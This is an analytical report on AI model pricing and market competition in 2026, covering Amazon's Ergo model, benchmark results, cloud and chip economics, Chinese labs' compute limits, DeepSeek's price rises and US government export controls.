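Amazon and Microsoft rent computing to labs, own shares in them, take a cut when customers buy models through their clouds, and sell models of their own. Gains in one of these businesses can partly offset losses in another. If Anthropic can keep charging a premium for Claude, Amazon gains as its supplier and shareholder. If prices fall to serving cost, Amazon's shares in Anthropic lose value, but companies will probably run far more AI on Amazon's machines. Amazon committed to invest a further $25 billion in Anthropic in April 2026, according to InterCapital.

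On 1 December Amazon also began competing more directly with Anthropic by releasing Ergo, a model that anyone can download. *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. On Amazon's cloud, Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, compared with $4 and $20 for Claude Opus 5.5.

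The table, from Amazon (2026), gives the percentage of tasks that each of four models solved. DeepSWE is a public test of programming. Amazon built the other two tests from its own work and kept their data out of Ergo's training.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Amazon's software tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
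| Amazon's very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 44.9 |

The open-weight models beat the closed ones on DeepSWE, the public test, but fell well behind on unpublished software tasks and solved at most about a third as many very long tasks as Opus 5.5. Someone looking only at DeepSWE would conclude that the frontier premium had no basis. Amazon had a strong incentive to choose tests that favored Ergo, so the closed models' lead on Amazon's own tasks is fairly strong evidence that their advantage is real.

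Ergo is still the better buy for a lot of work. Amazon says a software task costs $1.41 with Ergo. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) puts that at a tenth of the cost with Opus 5.5, which implies about $14 with Opus. If attempts are independent and checking is free, a finished task costs $2.16 with Ergo and about $16.50 with Opus. Opus becomes cheaper only when checking each attempt costs more than about $40, or 48 minutes of work at $50 an hour. A small bug fix rarely needs that much checking, but a change to a bank's payment system might.

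Other hosts can also download Ergo and undercut Amazon's price, so Amazon needs another way to profit from it, such as running it faster. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that Ergo normally produces more than 400 tokens a second on Amazon's cloud, and 2,200 in a preview that uses a new Amazon chip. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's AI models and chips, said the company would also adapt its partners' models to that chip. Amazon could then charge for speed even if customers preferred Claude to Ergo.

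Microsoft's best case depends less on chips than on its office software, which it already sells to most large companies and can add AI to, and on its share of about a fifth of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft gets paid that share even when OpenAI makes a loss, but the payment shrinks if prices fall faster than use grows. Microsoft also develops its own models, but businesses spend far more on those of the three leading labs, so it still depends on other companies for the best ones.

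Both companies would suffer in a glut because they own the data centres. Brookings cites Bloomberg's estimate that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta would spend about three times as much on capital projects in 2026 as in 2024.

### OpenAI

ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Sacra, and most of them don't buy tokens. Falling token prices therefore don't reduce what OpenAI earns from these users, and falling serving costs save it money. In 2025 OpenAI spent roughly $4.3 billion running models for people who paid nothing. Spread over a billion people, that is $4.30 each a year, which a modest amount of advertising could cover. OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT's free version and its cheap Go subscription. The cost per person has probably risen as people give ChatGPT longer tasks, but OpenAI can limit what free users get.

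Lower prices would hurt OpenAI's sales to companies. OpenAI expected business customers to provide more than half its revenue by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO*.

OpenAI's weakest point is the size of its spending plans. In March Brookings reported that it was on track to spend $1.4 trillion over eight to ten years, or $140 billion to $175 billion a year. Its run rate, a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, was $40 billion in the summer. Anthropic has committed to spend an average of $116 billion a year on computing from late 2027 to 2030, and Sacra estimates that its run rate reached $80 billion in October. On those figures, OpenAI's revenue would have to roughly quadruple to match its planned yearly spending, while Anthropic's would have to grow by about half. The comparison is rough because OpenAI may have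 changed its plans since March and the two labs may count revenue differently.

OpenAI also rents most of its computing. Designing its own chips could let it keep some of the profit that now goes to its suppliers. Axios reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic hope to do this, but Google has a long head start.

If a few sellers share the market, OpenAI's consumer business makes it a likely survivor. If prices settle at serving cost, it could survive as a consumer company with a less profitable business selling tokens. Either way, it has to find the money for the computing it has ordered.

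### Anthropic

Anthropic has the most at stake in whether frontier models keep their price premium. It sells mainly to businesses, and its existing customers spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier, according to Sacra. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, and together they provided 74 per cent of revenue.

That is good evidence that customers value Claude, but weaker evidence that they would find it hard to leave, because a company that pays by use can cut its spending as quickly as it raised it.

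Anthropic's most unusual weakness is that its main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft, also compete with it by developing their own models. Kahn reports that by the October filing Anthropic had committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, of which at least $389.9 billion, or 82 per cent, was for these four companies.

Suppose a cloud company spends $1.73 an hour to own and run a chip and rents it to a lab for $3. If the chip produces 32 million tokens an hour, as Nvidia's B200 did in the Qwen3.5 test, a million tokens cost the cloud company 5.4 cents and the lab 9.4 cents. While customers pay 80 cents, the difference hardly matters. If competition pushed the price down to 8 cents, the cloud company could still profit from its own model, while the lab would lose money on every sale.

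The suppliers also have reasons not to squeeze Anthropic. It has promised them hundreds of billions of dollars, and Amazon and Google would lose money on their shares if it failed. They can't easily control it either. Anthropic told investors that its strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares, and that its founders will have 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. It can also use the competition between Amazon and Google to seek better terms, although long contracts limit how much of its computing it can move between them at once.

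Anthropic would reduce this dependence by designing its own chips, but its chip team had only 15 people in November 2026, according to a report in The Information that Sacra cites. For the next few years, its best protection is a model good enough to sell far above cost.

### Meta and SpaceX

Meta can pay for frontier models out of its advertising income. It doesn't need to sell tokens, because it can use AI in its social networks and advertising, so it would benefit if prices fell to serving cost. It also has the computing power to compete. Its Prometheus site is one of several that have held the record for the largest AI data centre (Cottier, 2026, *Largest AI Data Center*). But that record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that rate a record-setting site would be a quarter of the size of the largest one 14 months later.

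Meta's weak point is its models. Its downloadable model, Muse Spark Open, solved 28 per cent of Amazon's software tasks, compared with 65 per cent for Ergo and 59 per cent for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon didn't report results for the closed Muse Spark, which may do better.

SpaceX, the owner of xAI, has the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Its coding application, Grok Build, connects it directly to developers. Anthropic pays SpaceX $15 billion a year for computing, so SpaceX could earn a good income from AI even if few people chose its models.

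The rental income also suggests that demand for SpaceX's own models is weak, since a company whose models were in great demand would probably keep those machines for its own customers. SpaceX may have had older capacity to spare after it built Colossus 2, but Grok Build also kept offering OpenAI's models after the takeover, which suggests that its users want them. Anthropic can cancel at short notice, so SpaceX could lose the income early in a glut, when rents were already falling.

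### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba

Chinese labs have the widest reach among developers who want cheap models. Brookings quotes Martin Casado of the venture capital firm a16z, who estimated an 80 per cent chance that a start-up seeking the firm's support was using a Chinese open model. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Popular models don't necessarily make much money for the labs that develop them. When an American host sells Kimi K3, the customer pays the host, and Moonshot may earn nothing. Alibaba is in a better position to earn money because it runs a large cloud business and can charge customers who use its Qwen models there. DeepSeek sells access to its own models, but any other host can offer them too.

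The labs' other weak point is computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They counted the cooling units on each building in satellite images, then calculated how much heat the units could remove and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. They used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips the buildings held.

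One estimate is that Horinger has about 113,000 Ascend chips, with the combined computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. That is about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. The estimate could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of that range is only about 12 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power use of Horinger's computers at 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing. Nvidia's B200 needs about 0.8 kilowatts for the same amount. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about 10 cents an hour for each H100's worth of computing.

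The hardware costs more too. Epoch AI estimates that the site cost $6.4 billion, or $79,000 for each H100's worth of computing. Spread over five years, that is $1.80 an hour, while the same amount of computing on B200s costs about 70 cents, including electricity. Buildings last longer than five years, so the true gap is smaller, but still much larger than any saving from cheap power.

Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, point to China's enormous investment in electricity. China also has more than 24 gigawatts of data centres, over 40 per cent of the United States' 56 gigawatts, according to Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*. But Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce only about 4 per cent as much computing power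 as Nvidia.

High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But it also expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period, which would undo much of Huawei's gain.

Chinese companies can get around the shortage in two ways, both of which depend on American policy. They can rent advanced Nvidia chips through cloud providers, with no limit on how many one customer may use, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. They could also buy older Nvidia chips if the US government allowed it. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

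DeepSeek has at least shown that Chinese chips can serve large numbers of customers. On 1 December it released the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950, with results from two hours of real traffic. Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, half got a first token within 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). An unnamed rival system in DeepSeek's comparison took 205 milliseconds to produce a first token, according to Faisal's *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (2026).

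DeepSeek reported revenue of 118 yuan, or about $17, per card per hour at off-peak prices (叶 (2026), in *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*). It didn't say what a card costs to run. If the cost were as high as the $6.75 an hour that a B200 rented for in September, the gross margin would still be 60 per cent. DeepSeek chose which two hours to publish, and nearly all the input came from its cache, so a typical host would probably earn less.

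钟新龙, a researcher at a Chinese government-linked institute, argues in 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) that Ascend chips may help DeepSeek most by freeing its Nvidia chips for research. Running a finished model is easier to adapt to a particular chip than training a new one. But DeepSeek will have to compete for Chinese chips. Faisal mentions reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving money budgeted for Nvidia chips in 2027 to Chinese ones.

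### When cheap models get more expensive

DeepSeek's prices in 2026 are a good test of whether providers can keep prices low when chips are scarce. In May it made a 75 per cent discount on V4 permanent, which set off a price war in China. By the end of June it was planning surcharges for busy hours (Jiang, 2026, *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*). In August it raised prices much further (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*).

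| V4 Pro, per million output tokens | Price |
|---|---|
| Before the discount (calculated) | $3.48 |
| After the discount | $0.87 |
| Busy hours, as announced in June | $1.77 |
| Busy hours from 16 August | $3.96 |
| Quiet hours from 16 August | $1.98 |

The busy-hour price ended up higher than the price before the discount. DeepSeek said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably", and charging half as much in quiet hours gives customers a reason to move work to those hours. A seller with full machines should price this way. But DeepSeek was also raising money and preparing to go public, so it may have wanted to show investors better margins.

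DeepSeek raised the output price of its smaller model, V4 Flash, from 28 cents to $1.32 in busy hours. If its other rates rose in proportion, the long programming session that cost 10 cents in April would cost about 46 cents in busy hours and 23 cents in quiet ones. The same session costs 18 cents with GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI launched in September. For a while at least, OpenAI, an American closed lab, may have been cheaper than DeepSeek.

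Customers could still look for another host of V4 Flash, but high chip rents raise the lowest price those hosts will accept too.

A shortage raises the price of cheap models by a larger percentage than the price of expensive ones. If higher rents added 5 cents to the cost of a million tokens, the price of a model that sold for 5 cents would have to double, while the price of Fable 5.2, at 81 cents per million tokens in a long session, would have to rise only 6 per cent. Even if the larger model's cost rose by 15 cents, its price would go up by less than a fifth. Open-weight models would still be cheaper, but some customers would find the better model worth the smaller relative difference in price.

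### Independent inference hosts

Independent hosts can accept prices at serving cost because they have no training costs to recover. They also don't depend on one lab, since they could sell DeepSeek's or Amazon's models if Moonshot stopped publishing its own. A host can also offer something the model's maker can't. According to Sacra, Fireworks runs Moonshot's Kimi K3 only on machines in the United States and keeps none of the customer's data. This addresses some of the concerns that deter American companies from using Chinese models.

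These hosts have little that a rival can't copy. Many rent their chips, so a chip shortage hurts them more than Amazon or Google, which can sell the same open-weight models on machines they own. Better software can help, but some of it is available to every host. TechNode notes that DeepSeek's released code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so any host can use it.

The release omits some of the most valuable parts, including the system that shares cached text across machines. 科技日报 reports that 97.2 per cent of DeepSeek's input came from the cache, leaving about 2,700 new tokens to process in an average request. A host that served 90 per cent from the cache would have to process 9,800, more than three times as many. Hosts with good engineers can build such a system themselves, but they have less traffic than DeepSeek over which to spread the cost.

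### Governments and permission to sell

Government action can shorten a lab's advantage even when no competitor has beaten it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let them return on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). If a lab can charge a premium for about four months before rivals catch up, those 19 days are about a sixth of that time.

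The order did little visible damage to Anthropic's finances, since its revenue still more than doubled that quarter. A longer order could have been serious, because Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models and can't rely on its older ones for long. Its customers could also have moved to OpenAI or Google while they waited.

An executive order that month asked labs to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order describes this as voluntary and says it creates no licence. But at the government's request, OpenAI at first limited who could use GPT-5.6, and Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials wouldn't explain how the arrangement works. Labs therefore can't be sure what they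 must do to keep selling their models.

A delay that applies to every American lab would leave their order unchanged but help foreign rivals catch up. If each American lab had to hold back a finished model for the full 30 days and Chinese labs didn't, a four-month lead would shrink to three. The hypothetical lab that must recover $1 billion during its lead by selling 60 trillion tokens a month would then have to charge $5.56 per million tokens above serving cost instead of $4.17. The real delay could be much shorter, because a lab can share a model while it finishes its own tests.

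Governments are also customers. In March Brookings wrote that the US Department of Defense was considering replacing Anthropic, until then its preferred supplier. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic named the Pentagon among the risks it described to investors. Stricter rules about who may buy could also reduce Anthropic's sales. Sacra estimates that customers who broke the company's terms provided 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion.

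The US government also protects American labs, mostly by limiting the chips that Chinese companies can buy. These limits keep DeepSeek short of machines and probably contributed to its price rises in August, but they don't stop American hosts from running DeepSeek's models on American chips. Australia, Taiwan and several American states barred DeepSeek's app from government devices in 2025. Those bans affect the company's own service but not downloaded copies of its model.

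A ban on selling Chinese models in any form would go much further. American hosts would lose many of their most popular products, and companies such as Cursor would have to replace models they had built on Chinese ones. OpenAI and Anthropic would face less competition for routine work and could raise the prices of their smaller models. The ban would be hard to enforce against companies that had already downloaded the models.

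Amazon's Ergo model would limit how far providers could raise prices. It solved more of Amazon's own software tasks than Kimi K3.1 Pro did, at about 10 per cent lower cost per task, and any host that accepts Amazon's licence can run it. After a ban, customers could still switch to a cheap American model, as long as Amazon kept releasing new versions.
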